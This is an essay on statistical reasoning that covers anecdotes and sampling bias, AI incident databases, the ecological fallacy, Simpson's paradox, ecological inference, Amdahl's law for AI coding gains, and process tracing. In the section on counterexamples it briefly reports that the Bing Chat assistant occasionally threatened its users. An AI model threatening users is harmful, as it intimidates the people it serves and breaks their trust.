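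*Metacognitive Myopia*, a review of research on reasoning, describes a naive tendency to take the validity of sampled information for granted, which may explain why people overlook how an anecdote reached them. People are often very sensitive to what is in a sample. A newspaper reader may correctly notice that eight of the last ten stories about an agency were negative without ever asking who chose those stories.

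Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, are more optimistic about people's grasp of sample size. They describe a problem in which people judge whether a hospital with 15 births a day or one with 45 will have more days on which at least 60% of the babies are boys. Most people answer that it makes no difference. In fact, this happens on about 30% of days at the small hospital and 12% at the large one, because small samples vary more. But people do understand this principle in familiar settings. If a man can't understand why all three of his grandchildren are boys, his puzzlement sounds peculiar, because three boys could easily be chance (the probability is 1 in 8). If he has nine grandchildren and they are all boys (1 in 512), his puzzlement makes sense.

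Nisbett and colleagues found that people are more likely to reason statistically when they can see how the sampling works and what part chance plays. Even children under ten understand that more spins make a spinner more likely to land on every colour. News readers, however, see only the stories that came out, not the process that produced them.

Researchers have also run many experiments on whether anecdotes persuade people more than statistics do, and several have combined the results in meta-analyses. The conclusions conflict:

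- Xu (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Effectiveness of Narrative vs. Statistical Evidence*, combined 65 comparisons from 50 studies, with 13,113 participants. The average effect was a correlation of 0.016, with a 95% interval from −0.014 to 0.045, so neither kind of evidence had a clear advantage. Stories did better in health messages that encouraged prevention.
- Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, analysed 61 papers and found that it depends on emotion. Anecdotes are more persuasive when the subject is a severe threat, a health issue or something that affects the reader personally, and statistics are more persuasive otherwise.
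- *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015) found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do.
- Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found that stories increased both people's sense of risk and their intention to act. The effect of statistics on attitudes depended more on circumstances, such as whether the figures were local.

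These findings may conflict less than they seem to. If anecdotes are more persuasive on emotional subjects and statistics are more persuasive on others, the average difference across all subjects could well be close to zero, as Xu found. But Xu also found no significant difference for health subjects as a whole, where Freling and colleagues would expect anecdotes to be more persuasive. The evidence that stories affect intentions is more consistent than the evidence that they affect beliefs.

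Even if anecdotes and statistics were equally persuasive on average, people would be giving anecdotes too much weight, because a statistic based on 1,000 cases is usually far better evidence than a single case. If Freling and colleagues are right, anecdotes are most persuasive on subjects such as pandemics, where a mistake could do great harm.

These experiments measure persuasion, which is not quite the same as judging how common something is. *Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports* (1994) comes closer to measuring that judgement. It used several versions of a magazine report on carjacking, which differed in how distorted the example cases were and how precisely the report gave the overall figures. Across experiments on examples in the news, the examples seem to affect people's estimates of frequency and public opinion more than their personal views, but this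 result is less robust once researchers account for dependence among many of the measurements.

Some related findings have not held up. Psychologists long believed that people give more to help one identified victim than one they know nothing about. A recent attempt to repeat one of the original experiments found no difference, and a reanalysis of earlier studies found signs of publication bias and an average effect of almost exactly zero. Publication bias is the tendency of journals to print striking results, much as newspapers do. These failures concern generosity, so they do not refute Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett's result about generalising, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on one striking experiment from 1980.

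### Counting AI incidents

Public databases of AI incidents depend on the same filters. The AI Incident Database collects cases in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a case, usually with a link to a news report, and editors decide whether to add it. The OECD runs a monitor that finds incidents by searching the news automatically. Both are likely to miss harms that no journalist covered, and neither counts the times people used AI and nothing went wrong.

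The number of incidents that such a database gains in a year is therefore roughly

uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms that reach the database

Suppose a database gains 200 incidents in one year and 300 in the next. The number has risen by 50%, but the change in harms per use depends on the other two factors:

| Uses of AI | Share of harms that reach the database | Harms per use |
|---|---|---|
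| Same | Same | Rise by 50% |
| Double | Same | Fall by 25% |
| Same | Doubles | Fall by 25% |
| Double | Doubles | Fall by 62.5% |
| Same | Halves | Triple |

The share of AI failures that get recorded could rise because journalists take more interest in AI, volunteers have more time to submit cases, or a new law requires companies to report their failures. It could fall if a type of failure becomes so common that newspapers stop covering it. Nobody can tell from the count of recorded failures alone which of these explanations is closest to the truth.

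A larger total can still matter, because it may mean there are more victims to help even if each use has become safer. But to show that AI systems are becoming more dangerous to use, someone would need to estimate how much people use them and to track a kind of harm for which the databases record about the same share of cases every year. The databases are more useful for showing what kinds of failure can occur.

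### Collecting cases that can answer the question

The woman can improve her search for blunders by writing down a rule before she looks at any cases. For example, she could examine every application for a new test that the agency received in the first six months of the pandemic, and count a rejection as a blunder if the agency later approved the same test unchanged. The rule prevents her from stopping at the first blunder or widening the definition when she finds too few.

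If there are too many cases to read, she should draw some at random. Suppose she draws 300 of the 10,000 decisions. The probability of finding no blunders is 74% if the blunder rate is 0.1% and 5% if it is 1%, so finding none favours the lower rate by about 15 to 1. Finding three favours the higher rate by about 68 to 1. She would learn far more from a few days' reading than from any number of stories from a search engine. Random drawing removes the selection by journalists, readers and herself, but she will still miss anything that nobody recorded.

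People who follow the news can apply a weaker version of this. Branwen recommends reading ten random stories instead of ten trending ones, and asking ten of one's own followers what they think instead of relying on ten online comments. These followers are not a random sample either, but they will at least have different biases and probably be less extreme.

She should then look for opposite cases, using the same sources, time and standard of proof. If she accepts a blocked test on the word of one newspaper, she should accept a quick approval on the same basis. An equal search may still turn up more failures than successes, because successes are seldom news. To allow for this, she can run the same search on a country that she thinks handled the pandemic well. If she finds about as many blunders there, her own stories are weak evidence.

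Finally, she should ask for the denominator, the number of occasions on which a blunder could have happened. Branwen imagines rules that would make writers account for it. Someone who wrote one page about a person whose dandruff cleared up after a treatment would have to write 100 pages about a trial in which 100 people tried it without success. A newspaper that gave every murder a headline would have to print 50 headlines when there were 50 fewer murders than the year before.

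The woman should put the denominator into the calculation, because she could hear it and still ignore it. Nisbett and colleagues describe an experiment in which most people who overheard someone apparently having an epileptic seizure never helped, or helped only after a long delay. Others who learned this still blamed one man's failure to help on his personality, as often as people who assumed that most had helped quickly. The woman may not know the exact denominator, but a rough figure is often enough. Five blunders in about 50 decisions is a rate of 10%, and five in about 5,000 is 0.1%, so she would have to be wrong about the number of decisions by a factor of 100 to confuse the two.

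## Why a finding at one level may not hold at the next

Suppose the woman draws thousands of officials' decisions at random and finds that experienced officials make half as many blunders as new ones. Agencies with more experienced staff could still blunder more often than other agencies if governments send their most experienced people to the agencies with the hardest work.

An inference from one level to the next can fail even when the data are perfect, because a relationship can shrink, disappear or reverse between levels. This differs from the chain from the blocked test to AI, where the evidence weakened because every link was unreliable.

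### Birthplace and illiteracy

The best-known example comes from Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). Sociologists at the time often had figures for areas but not for people, so they used correlations between areas to draw conclusions about their residents. Robinson used the 1930 American census, which recorded both, to compare area-level and individual-level correlations for about 97 million people aged ten and over.

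| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | 48 states | Nine census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

In the first row, the correlation between areas has the right sign but is about four or five times too strong. In the second row, the sign is wrong. About 9.9% of people born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the United States, yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. (Robinson used some incorrect state figures. A correction in 2011 changed −0.53 to −0.46, which is still clearly negative.)

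The usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was unusually literate. They raised illiteracy a little in those states, but not enough to match the level in the states they avoided. The correlation between states therefore mostly reflects where immigrants chose to live, and is weak evidence of whether they could read.

Robinson argued more generally that any given correlation among areas is consistent with many different correlations among individuals. A state's totals show how many people were born abroad and how many were illiterate, but not how many were both. If a town of 100 people has ten immigrants and ten illiterate people, all ten immigrants might be illiterate, or none might.

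### Splitting a correlation into two parts

We can calculate how the levels fit together. Each person's value of a variable X is the average for that person's group plus the person's deviation from that average. The same is true of a second variable Y. If we measure both from their overall averages, multiply them and average over everybody, the products of a group average and an individual deviation cancel, because deviations add up to zero in every group. What remains is

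total covariance = covariance between group averages + average covariance within groups

Let a² be the share of the variance of X that lies between groups, and b² the same share for Y. Dividing by the standard deviations of X and Y gives

r = ab × r(between) + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) × r(within)

where r is the correlation among all individuals, r(between) is the correlation between group averages, with each group weighted by its size, and r(within) is the correlation among members of the same group.

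For illiteracy and birthplace, most of the variation was among people in the same state, since every state had both literate and illiterate inhabitants. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the variance of each variable lay between states. Then ab is 0.05, and the correlation of −0.526 between states contributes only −0.026 to the total. The correlation within states must be about 0.152, because

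0.05 × (−0.526) + 0.95 × 0.152 = 0.118

A strong correlation between areas can therefore involve only a very small part of the variation among people. The correlation also tends to grow as the areas get larger, because averaging over more people removes more of the differences between individuals. Robinson's correlation, for example, rose when he moved from states to census divisions.

Robinson used a version of this formula to show that the correlations for areas and individuals can be equal only if the correlation within areas is at least as strong as the total correlation. He claimed that the correlation within areas is never stronger than the total, so the area and individual correlations could hardly ever be equal. His own birthplace figures contradict that claim. Their total correlation is positive and the part between states is negative, so the correlation within states has to be stronger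 than the total. His practical advice is still sound because the area and individual correlations would be equal only by coincidence.

*Ecological fallacy and covariates* (Gnaldi, Tomaselli and Forcina, 2015) gives an example small enough to check by hand. It has two polling stations, and we can assume that each has 1,000 registered voters.

| | Men who voted | Women who voted | Everyone who voted |
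|---|---|---|---|
| Station 1 | 150 of 200 (75%) | 550 of 800 (69%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |
| Station 2 | 300 of 600 (50%) | 100 of 400 (25%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| Both | 450 of 800 (56%) | 650 of 1,200 (54%) | 1,100 of 2,000 (55%) |

Men were more likely to vote than women at both stations, but the station with more men had the lower turnout.

The first station's share of men is 0.20 below the average of 0.40, and its turnout is 0.15 above the average of 0.55. At the second station, both differences have the opposite sign. The covariance between stations is therefore −0.20 × 0.15, or −0.030. Within the first station, 15% of people are men who voted. If sex and voting were unrelated, the share would be 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%, so the covariance is 0.010. Within the second station, the covariance is 0.30 − 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.060, so the average within stations is 0.035. The total covariance is −0.030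 + 0.035, or 0.005.

In terms of correlations, r(between) is −1, as it must be when two points lie on a falling line, and r(within) is about 0.165. The formula gives

0.123 × (−1) + 0.870 × 0.165 = 0.02

The same 2,000 people thus yield a perfect negative correlation, a modest positive one and one close to zero. All three figures are correct because each is the answer to a different question.

### Simpson's paradox

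When a relationship holds in every group but reverses in the combined data, statisticians call it Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 article by Edward Simpson. Charpentier (2025), in *When Numbers Mislead Us*, points out that Simpson did not consider it a paradox. The reversal can happen because an overall rate depends on the size of each group as well as on the rate within it.

Charpentier illustrates it with two imaginary hospitals. At hospital A, 60% of seriously ill patients and 20% of the others die. At hospital B, 70% and 30% die. Hospital A has the lower death rate for both kinds of patient. But 60 of its 80 patients are seriously ill, compared with 20 of 80 at hospital B, so its overall death rate is 50%, while hospital B's is only 40%.

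A similar pattern occurred in 1973 at the University of California, Berkeley, where graduate programmes admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. This looked like discrimination, but four of the six departments in Charpentier's table admitted a higher proportion of women than of men. One department accepted 62% of its male applicants and 82% of its female ones, but 825 men applied to it and only 108 women. More women than men applied to two departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Statisticians who allowed for which departments people applied to found a small bias in favour of women.

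The same thing can happen when people compare whole countries. Charpentier cites a 1986 study in which Sweden had a higher death rate than Costa Rica, 9.29 per thousand against 8.12, although Swedes were less likely to die at every age. Sweden's overall rate was higher because it had many more old people, while half of Costa Rica's people were under 20.

Whether to break data down into groups depends on the question. Someone planning how many funerals each country will need should use the overall death rates, while a comparison of the countries' health systems should compare people of the same age. Breaking the data down can also hide the effect being studied. If a university discouraged women from applying to its least selective departments, a comparison within departments would not show this.

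### Two directions of the same error

The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from data on groups, and the atomistic fallacy is the reverse. Both involve assuming that the correlation between groups is the same as the correlation within them.

A common textbook example concerns income and heart disease. Suppose that heart disease is more common in rich countries than in poor ones, perhaps because people there live longer, eat more and do less physical work, but that within each country the rich have less of it than the poor, because they smoke less and see better doctors. Researchers with accurate data could still draw the wrong conclusion from either pattern. One who had only national figures might conclude that a pay rise would increase a person's risk, which is the ecological fallacy. One who had studied individuals in one country might predict that heart disease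 will decline as a poor country grows richer, which is the atomistic fallacy.

Suicide data show the same pattern. *Mind the level*, a critique of two psychology articles, cites evidence that richer countries tend to have higher suicide rates (a correlation of 0.28). Across neighbourhoods, the correlation between wealth and suicide is almost always negative, and among individuals, low social status is a risk factor. In another of its examples, religious countries tend to have less satisfied people (a correlation of −0.50), but religious individuals tend to be more satisfied than others.

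Countries where people smoke more cigarettes tend to have longer life expectancy, as Charpentier notes, because many of those countries are rich and have good hospitals. People already know that smoking shortens lives, so they won't conclude from this correlation across countries that individual smokers live longer. Such a wrong conclusion is harder to notice when people don't already know what happens at the lower level.

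Psychologists knew about the problem before Robinson. *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (Gelman, 2011) quotes an article by Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer that traces it to a 1939 paper by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike. Hanan Selvin named the problem the "ecological fallacy" in 1958. "Ecological" here refers to groups and areas, not to nature.

Robinson's article was so influential that many researchers came to distrust all data about groups. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes a resulting belief in "individualistic primacy", the view that associations among individuals are intrinsically more truthful than those among groups. For some questions this view makes sense. Asbestos in a neighbourhood can cause disease only in people who were exposed to it, so a doctor studying the disease needs to know who was exposed.

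Data about individuals can leave out a cause that affects a whole group. According to Harvard Medical School, the epidemiologist S. V. Subramanian and his colleagues reanalysed the 1930 census figures for literacy by race in each state. States with legally segregated schools had more illiteracy among both Black and white people, and the difference was larger for Black people. Nobody could have discovered this by studying individuals in a single state, because everyone there lived under the same law.

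Subramanian's group accepted Robinson's calculations but objected to the conclusion that researchers should study only individuals, and argued for models that include both levels. Glenn Firebaugh, a sociologist who commented on their work, blamed later readers more than Robinson for that conclusion, because Robinson had only warned against one kind of inference. Nancy Krieger, one of Subramanian's co-authors, connects the success of Robinson's article to the Cold War, when American academics who questioned individualism could lose funding or their jobs. This may help explain why researchers were so receptive to the article, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

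The atomistic fallacy also occurs when individuals compete. One person who stands up at a concert sees better, but if everyone stands up, nobody does. A student with an extra qualification may be more likely to get a job, but if every student earned one, there might be no more jobs than before. An experiment on a few students could measure the individual benefit perfectly and still give the wrong estimate of how a policy would affect the whole country.

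### What aggregate data can reveal

Researchers often have to use data about groups. Ballots are secret, so researchers who want to know how different groups voted have to work from the totals for each district. Statisticians call this ecological inference, and American courts rely on it when they decide whether voters in a place are divided by race.

The difficulty is that each district gives one equation with two unknowns. If x is the proportion of men in a district and y is the turnout, then

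y = x × (men's turnout) + (1 − x) × (women's turnout)

In the first polling station, this is 0.7 = 0.2 × (men's turnout) + 0.8 × (women's turnout), which many pairs of numbers satisfy.

A common method, Goodman regression, fits a straight line through all the districts and extends it to imaginary districts containing only men or only women. In the example, turnout falls by 30 points while the proportion of men rises by 40, so the line has a slope of −0.75. It implies a turnout of 85% for women and 10% for men, but the true figures were 54% and 56%.

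According to Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, this method works if the average behaviour of each group is unrelated to the group's share of the district and to the district's size. Men in districts with many men would then vote, on average, as often as men elsewhere, and the same goes for women. But in the example, turnout falls sharply among both sexes from the first station to the second.

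In the 1968 presidential election, the segregationist candidate George Wallace did best in North Carolina counties with many Black residents, so the regression implies that Black people were more likely than others to vote for him. But in a survey of the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black voters said they had done so. White people in those North Carolina counties were more likely to vote for Wallace than white people elsewhere. In neighbouring South Carolina, counties with more Black residents gave Wallace fewer votes, so the same method correctly implies that Black people were less likely to vote for him. A researcher who had only the county totals could not have told which state's result was wrong.

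Researchers can make a weaker assumption if they know more about each district. If they know its average income, for instance, they need only assume that among districts with similar incomes, each group's behaviour is unrelated to its share of the population. However, Kuriwaki and McCartan point out two difficulties. The first is that a characteristic that explains the behaviour may also explain nearly all the variation in the groups' shares, leaving too little to estimate anything. In the 1968 example, this would happen with the proportion of people in each county who were enslaved in 1860. The second is that the assumption can't be tested from the totals. Gnaldi and colleagues explain that examining the errors doesn't help, because fitting a regression makes the errors uncorrelated with the groups' shares whether or not the assumption is true.

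There are a few datasets in which researchers can check the results because individual records happen to exist. Kuriwaki and McCartan used two:

- In North Carolina, the public list of about 5.1 million voters gives each person's race and party. In fact, 73.8% of Black voters and 19.5% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54 points. A well-known method that the political scientist Gary King published in 1997 gave a gap of 72 points from the totals for 2,465 precincts. Adding information about income, education, age and location reduced the error by 6 points.
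- Anonymous ballots from 63 congressional districts in 2020 show how many people voted for one party's presidential candidate and the other party's candidate for the House of Representatives. The true figure was 5.2%, and the methods tended to give lower ones. In part of Wisconsin, 16% of Joe Biden's voters chose the Republican for the House, but a straight line through the precincts gave 9%. The same line implied that 102% of Donald Trump's voters chose him.

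The two errors have a similar cause. Black voters in heavily Black precincts are more likely to be Democrats than Black voters in mixed ones, and people in precincts where nearly everyone supports one party are less likely to split their vote. These one-sided precincts have the greatest influence on the line, but their residents are not typical of the group. King's method makes fuller use of the 0 to 100 limit on percentages, but it relies on the same assumption as the straight line.

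Researchers can sometimes do without the assumption if they accept a range instead of a single figure. At the first station, turnout was 70% and women were 80% of the electorate. Even if every man voted, at least 62.5% of the women must have voted too. The same reasoning applied to both stations puts women's turnout between 42% and 92% and men's between 0% and 75%. These ranges must contain the true figures, but they are too wide to show which sex voted more.

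*Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that two differences in an outcome have the same sign, not how large they are. The first is the difference between groups within the same area. The second is the difference within one group between areas where that group is common and areas where it is rare. The paper applies this assumption to COVID-19 vaccination among Democrats and Republicans in American counties. If Republicans are less willing than their Democratic neighbours to get vaccinated, then counties with many Republicans will probably also have policies and social norms that discourage everyone from getting vaccinated.

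With this assumption, the county totals imply that between 61% and 81% of Democrats and between 33% and 56% of Republicans were vaccinated. The range for the gap between the parties is about two-thirds narrower than without the assumption, and it excludes zero. Elzayn and colleagues also checked the signs in the health records of about a million people, whom they matched to voter registration lists. Those people may not have been typical, but a sample can show the direction of a difference even if it isn't good enough to measure its size.

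The assumption does not always hold. At each of the two polling stations, men are more likely to vote than women, but both sexes are less likely to vote at the station with more men. Anyone who assumed that the pattern across stations also held within them would wrongly conclude that men were less likely to vote.

Researchers can also ask how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to change their answer. Kuriwaki and McCartan compared such a factor with the ones they had measured. For North Carolina, they could not think of anything strong enough to eliminate the gap between Black and white voters, so they remained confident that the gap exists, although they knew its size only roughly. But for the vote for Wallace, an unmeasured factor as strong as the difference between states could easily reverse the result.

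A court rejected this kind of inference after the 2004 election for governor of Washington state. The losing side found that some people had voted illegally and wanted the judge to assume that they had voted like the rest of their precincts. An expert witness compared this to estimating the baseball star Ichiro Suzuki's batting average from his team's average.

### From faster coding to a more productive economy

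People often move up several levels at once when they discuss AI. They see a programmer finish a task in a third of the usual time and predict that companies will soon produce three times as much software. This can be the atomistic fallacy even if they measured the programmer's time correctly.

Suppose that coding takes up 30% of a developer's working time, and that AI makes it 2.8 times faster. The other 70% goes on meetings, planning, testing and reviewing other people's code, and takes as long as before. The whole job now takes

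0.7 + 0.3/2.8 = 0.807

of the original time. The developer works 1/0.807, or about 1.24, times as fast. Computer scientists know this calculation as Amdahl's law. In general, if a proportion f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times faster. Even if coding took no time at all, the developer would be only 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That work becomes 2.8 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
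|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.24 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.63 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 2.37 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

If coding is 30% of a job, an AI model that is much better at coding would make little difference to the job as a whole. A model that also helps with the other 70% would matter more.

The gain shrinks again at each higher level. Suppose developers do 20% of the work at their company, and companies like theirs do 10% of the work in the economy. These shares are made up, but the same arithmetic applies to any others.

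| Level | Share of the work that becomes faster | Time saved | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | | 64% | 2.80 |
| A developer's whole job | 30% | 19% | 1.24 |
| The company | 20% | 3.9% | 1.04 |
| The economy | 10% | 0.4% | 1.004 |

The proportion of time saved at each level is the proportion saved at the level below, multiplied by that lower level's share of the work. The numbers shrink much as the gaps did in the chain from the blocked test to AI, but here the effect itself gets smaller, even if every number is correct.

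Amdahl's law assumes that people spend the time they save on more of the same mix of work. If different people handle each stage, a bottleneck can limit the gain more than the law predicts. For example, if a team writes 10 changes a week and its reviewers can check 12, all 10 get finished. If AI raises the number of changes to 28, the reviewers can check only 12 of them. Coding has gone up by 180% but finished work by only 20%, and 16 unchecked changes join the queue every week. If the reviewers had already been at capacity, finished work would not have gone up.

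Competition can reduce the gain further. A company that releases twice as many apps may attract many more users, partly from its rivals. If every company does the same, total use may hardly change, because people have only so many hours a day to use apps. A study of individual companies would then find that AI greatly increases their number of users, while a study of the whole market would find almost no effect on total use.

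One could object that the gains for companies and economies look small only because it is too early to measure them. A company that buys an AI coding tool has to train its staff, change how it plans and reviews work, and decide what to build with the extra capacity. New products then need time to find customers. On this view, big gains on individual tasks will eventually lead to big gains for the economy.

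The bottleneck and the delay would have the same effect in the first year, so a single early figure for the whole economy cannot distinguish them, though there are several other ways to do so.

The most direct test is to follow companies for several years after they adopt AI. If delay is the main reason, their gains should keep growing even if the AI tools don't improve. If there is a fixed bottleneck, the gains should level off soon after people have learned to use the tools. The comparison has to be between companies that have used similar tools for different lengths of time, because the average gain for all companies would also rise if more companies adopted AI and each gained only 4%.

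Early adopters may also have been better managed to begin with. The companies that use AI most might then release the most software even if AI made no difference within any of them. This is the same problem as with immigrants and literate states. A large company could reduce it by choosing at random which teams get the tools first.

Unfinished work also helps identify the cause of a delay. If reviewing is the bottleneck, unreviewed code will pile up and developers will wait longer for approval. If the delay comes from the time customers need to discover new products, releases should rise first, then users, then revenue, and the review queue should not grow.

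A company can also test a suspected bottleneck by removing it. It could double the number of reviewers for a randomly chosen half of its teams but not the rest. If the teams with more reviewers quickly finish more work, reviewing was holding them back. If nothing changes, the constraint is somewhere else or the benefits need more time.

Bottlenecks and delays can also occur together, since a company may need years to remove a bottleneck. It might automate its tests in the first year, reorganise its reviews in the second and drop unnecessary approvals in the third. Its gains would rise in steps, and Amdahl's law, applied to today's shares of the work, would underestimate the eventual effect. The limit it gives is reliable only while people still do the other 70% of the work in the old way.

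Inferring from the economy down to the programmer is no safer. If national productivity has not visibly changed, that doesn't show that AI fails to help people write code. In the example above, coding 2.8 times faster raises the economy's output by only 0.4%, and ordinary year-to-year variation could easily hide a change of that size.

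## When low-level data is the right thing to analyse

Low-level data is the right thing to analyse when the question is about one person or one decision. Suppose the director of the laboratory whose test the agency blocked wants to know whether the agency broke its own rules. The average over 10,000 other decisions gives her only a starting point. If the agency breaks its rules in 1% of cases, she starts with odds of 1 to 99. A letter in her file that is 500 times as probable if the agency broke the rules as if it followed them would raise the probability from 1% to 83%. The letter and her question are about the same decision, so she doesn't weaken the evidence by generalising from one case to many.

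Low-level data is also best for finding out whether something can happen or how it happens, and for studying high-level outcomes that a few people will decide. Sometimes it is the only data available, because no high-level case has occurred yet.

### Whether something can happen at all

One reliable counterexample, however narrow, refutes a claim that something never happens. In February 2023, Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, and users found that it occasionally threatened them (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*). One genuine conversation like this was enough to refute the claim that a large company would never release a chatbot that threatens its users, but it was hardly any evidence about how often Bing Chat did so.

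The counterexample has to be genuine. Suppose a screenshot of a threat has a 50% chance of turning up if the claim is false. If the claim is true, such a screenshot can turn up only through forgery or error. A 20% chance of that gives a likelihood ratio of only 2.5 against the claim, but if careful checking reduces the chance to 1%, the ratio rises to 50. So checking one counterexample thoroughly is usually better than collecting ten doubtful ones.

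A well-chosen case can be strong evidence, even though most claims about societies allow for exceptions and so can't be refuted outright by one case. In *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, Flyvbjerg (2006) argues that whether we can generalise from a single case depends on the case and how it was chosen. His example of what he calls a critical case comes from physics, where a feather and a piece of lead are shown to fall at the same speed in a vacuum. If weight makes no difference for two such extreme materials, it probably makes none for the materials in between.

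His example from social science is a study of British workers by John Goldthorpe and colleagues in the 1960s. They wanted to test the thesis that well-paid workers were becoming middle class, so they chose Luton, a town where high wages and stable employers made the thesis likely to hold. They still found that a separate working-class culture had survived there.

Some invented probabilities show why Luton was a better choice than an average town:

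| | Working-class culture survives if the thesis is true | If the thesis is false | Likelihood ratio against the thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luton | 5% | 70% | 14 |
| An average town | 40% | 90% | 2.25 |

If the thesis had even odds beforehand, the same finding would lower its probability to 7% in Luton but only to 31% in an average town. Anecdotes seldom have this advantage. Goldthorpe and colleagues chose Luton before they knew what they would find, whereas people usually hear an anecdote because of how it turned out.

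### Finding a mechanism

Statistics on thousands of applications might show that an agency rejected most tests from outside laboratories, but not why. To find that out, someone has to follow at least one application through the agency and read what the officials wrote at each stage. Social scientists call this process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes it as a way to draw conclusions from diagnostic pieces of evidence within a case, often by following the order of events.

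Suppose an investigator thinks that the official blocked the outside test to protect the agency's own test. There are four kinds of evidence to look for:

- **A straw in the wind** points slightly towards one explanation. For example, the official may have often praised the agency's test.
- **A hoop test** is one that the explanation has to pass to stay plausible. The official must have known that the agency had its own test. Passing proves little, because an official with other motives would probably have known too.
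- **A smoking gun** is strong evidence if it turns up, but its absence means little. An example is an email in which the official gives this reason. Few people would write such an email even if the explanation were true.
- **A doubly decisive test** is strong evidence either way. The investigator might have a full recording of the meeting at which the official explained the decision in private.

Collier classifies the tests by whether passing them is necessary or sufficient for accepting an explanation, though he warns against taking this rigidly. Bennett, in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (Spring 2014), considers those words too categorical, because evidence never makes an explanation completely certain. A measurement may be wrong, or there may be a better explanation that nobody has thought of. He uses likelihood ratios instead. The smoking-gun figures below are his, and the others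 are illustrative. All four rows start from a 40% probability that the explanation is true.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is true | If it is false | Likelihood ratio if found | If not found | 40% becomes, if found | If not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 | 50% | 31% |
| Hoop | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 0.25 | 44% | 14% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 5% | 4 | 0.84 | 73% | 36% |
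| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.05 | 93% | 3% |

A hoop test for an explanation is also a smoking-gun test for its opposite. Learning that the official had never heard of the agency's test would divide the odds by four, just as finding the email would multiply them by four.

Several weak tests can add up to strong evidence. Five independent tests with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 7.6, which would raise the probability from 40% to 84%. But the tests must be independent, so an email and a memo that copies it count as one test.

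Investigators can also use this arithmetic to check for overconfidence. To go from 40% to 95% confidence in an explanation, an investigator needs evidence that is just over 28 times as probable if the explanation is true as if it is false. An investigator who doesn't think the evidence is that strong should be less than 95% confident.

Evidence that fits an explanation can still count against it if it fits a rival better. Collier illustrates process tracing with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, John Straker, dies of a blow to the head. Someone had drugged the stable boy with opium in a dish of curried mutton. The police suspect Fitzroy Simpson, a stranger who had been lurking around the stable, and the drugging seems to fit their theory. But Holmes realises that curry hides the taste of opium. A stranger could hardly have arranged for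 the household to eat curry that night, so the curry is much more probable if somebody in the house was responsible.

Rival explanations can both be true, as Collier acknowledged in a 2019 addendum. The official may have wanted to protect the agency's test and also honestly doubted the laboratory's. Evidence of one motive may not be evidence against the other, so the investigator should compare three explanations (either motive alone, or both).

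Researchers disagree about whether to put numbers on such evidence. Zaks (2022) worked through a deliberately simple example, the evidence in a murder, and listed every complication she met. She argues that researchers' practice persistently departs from the principles of Bayesian process tracing. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, are much more positive about the method. The investigator's probabilities will be guesses, but writing them down is still useful because it makes the investigator ask how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were false, which people easily forget to do.

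Knowing why the official blocked the test would do little to answer the woman's question about AI unless the reason revealed a connection that doesn't depend on the pandemic response. For example, if officials throughout the government are punished for a bad approval but not for a delay, the same incentive could affect those who regulate AI. She would then have a reason to look for that incentive in other agencies and could count how often it causes delays there.

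### What case studies can establish

Flyvbjerg defends case studies more broadly than the Luton example requires. He points out that experts rely on close knowledge of several thousand concrete cases, while people who have learned only general rules remain beginners. He also argues that social science has found no predictive theories that hold in every context, and probably can't find any. He therefore considers knowledge of particular cases more valuable than a "vain search" for universal laws. He notes that Donald Campbell, a leading methodologist, once considered single-case studies almost worthless but later became one of their strongest supporters.

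The political scientist David Laitin, in *The Perestroikan Challenge to Social Science*, had already replied to an earlier book in which Flyvbjerg made a similar argument. As University of Chicago Magazine summarises it, Laitin objects that a narrative relies too heavily on one person's interpretation and tends to miss counterintuitive facts that researchers can find only by comparing many cases. He wants researchers to combine narrative with statistics and formal models. In *A Perestroikan Straw Man Answers Back* (2004), Flyvbjerg answered that Laitin had badly misrepresented the book, and that political science could not become predictive in the way natural science is.

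Flyvbjerg and Laitin disagree partly because they have different questions in mind. *The Perestroika debate in political science*, a 2008 summary of the dispute, gives the example of a city deciding on its economic strategy. To understand that decision, a researcher needs to study the city closely, as Flyvbjerg recommends. Laitin's objection applies when the researcher wants to know how cities usually decide, because that requires studying other cities too.

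Flyvbjerg's examples also depend on more than one case. An expert who has seen several thousand cases has a large sample, even if they never calculate an average. Luton was a critical case only because the researchers had reason to think that high wages and stable jobs would favour a middle-class identity. Telling a critical case from an unusual one requires some general knowledge of this kind.

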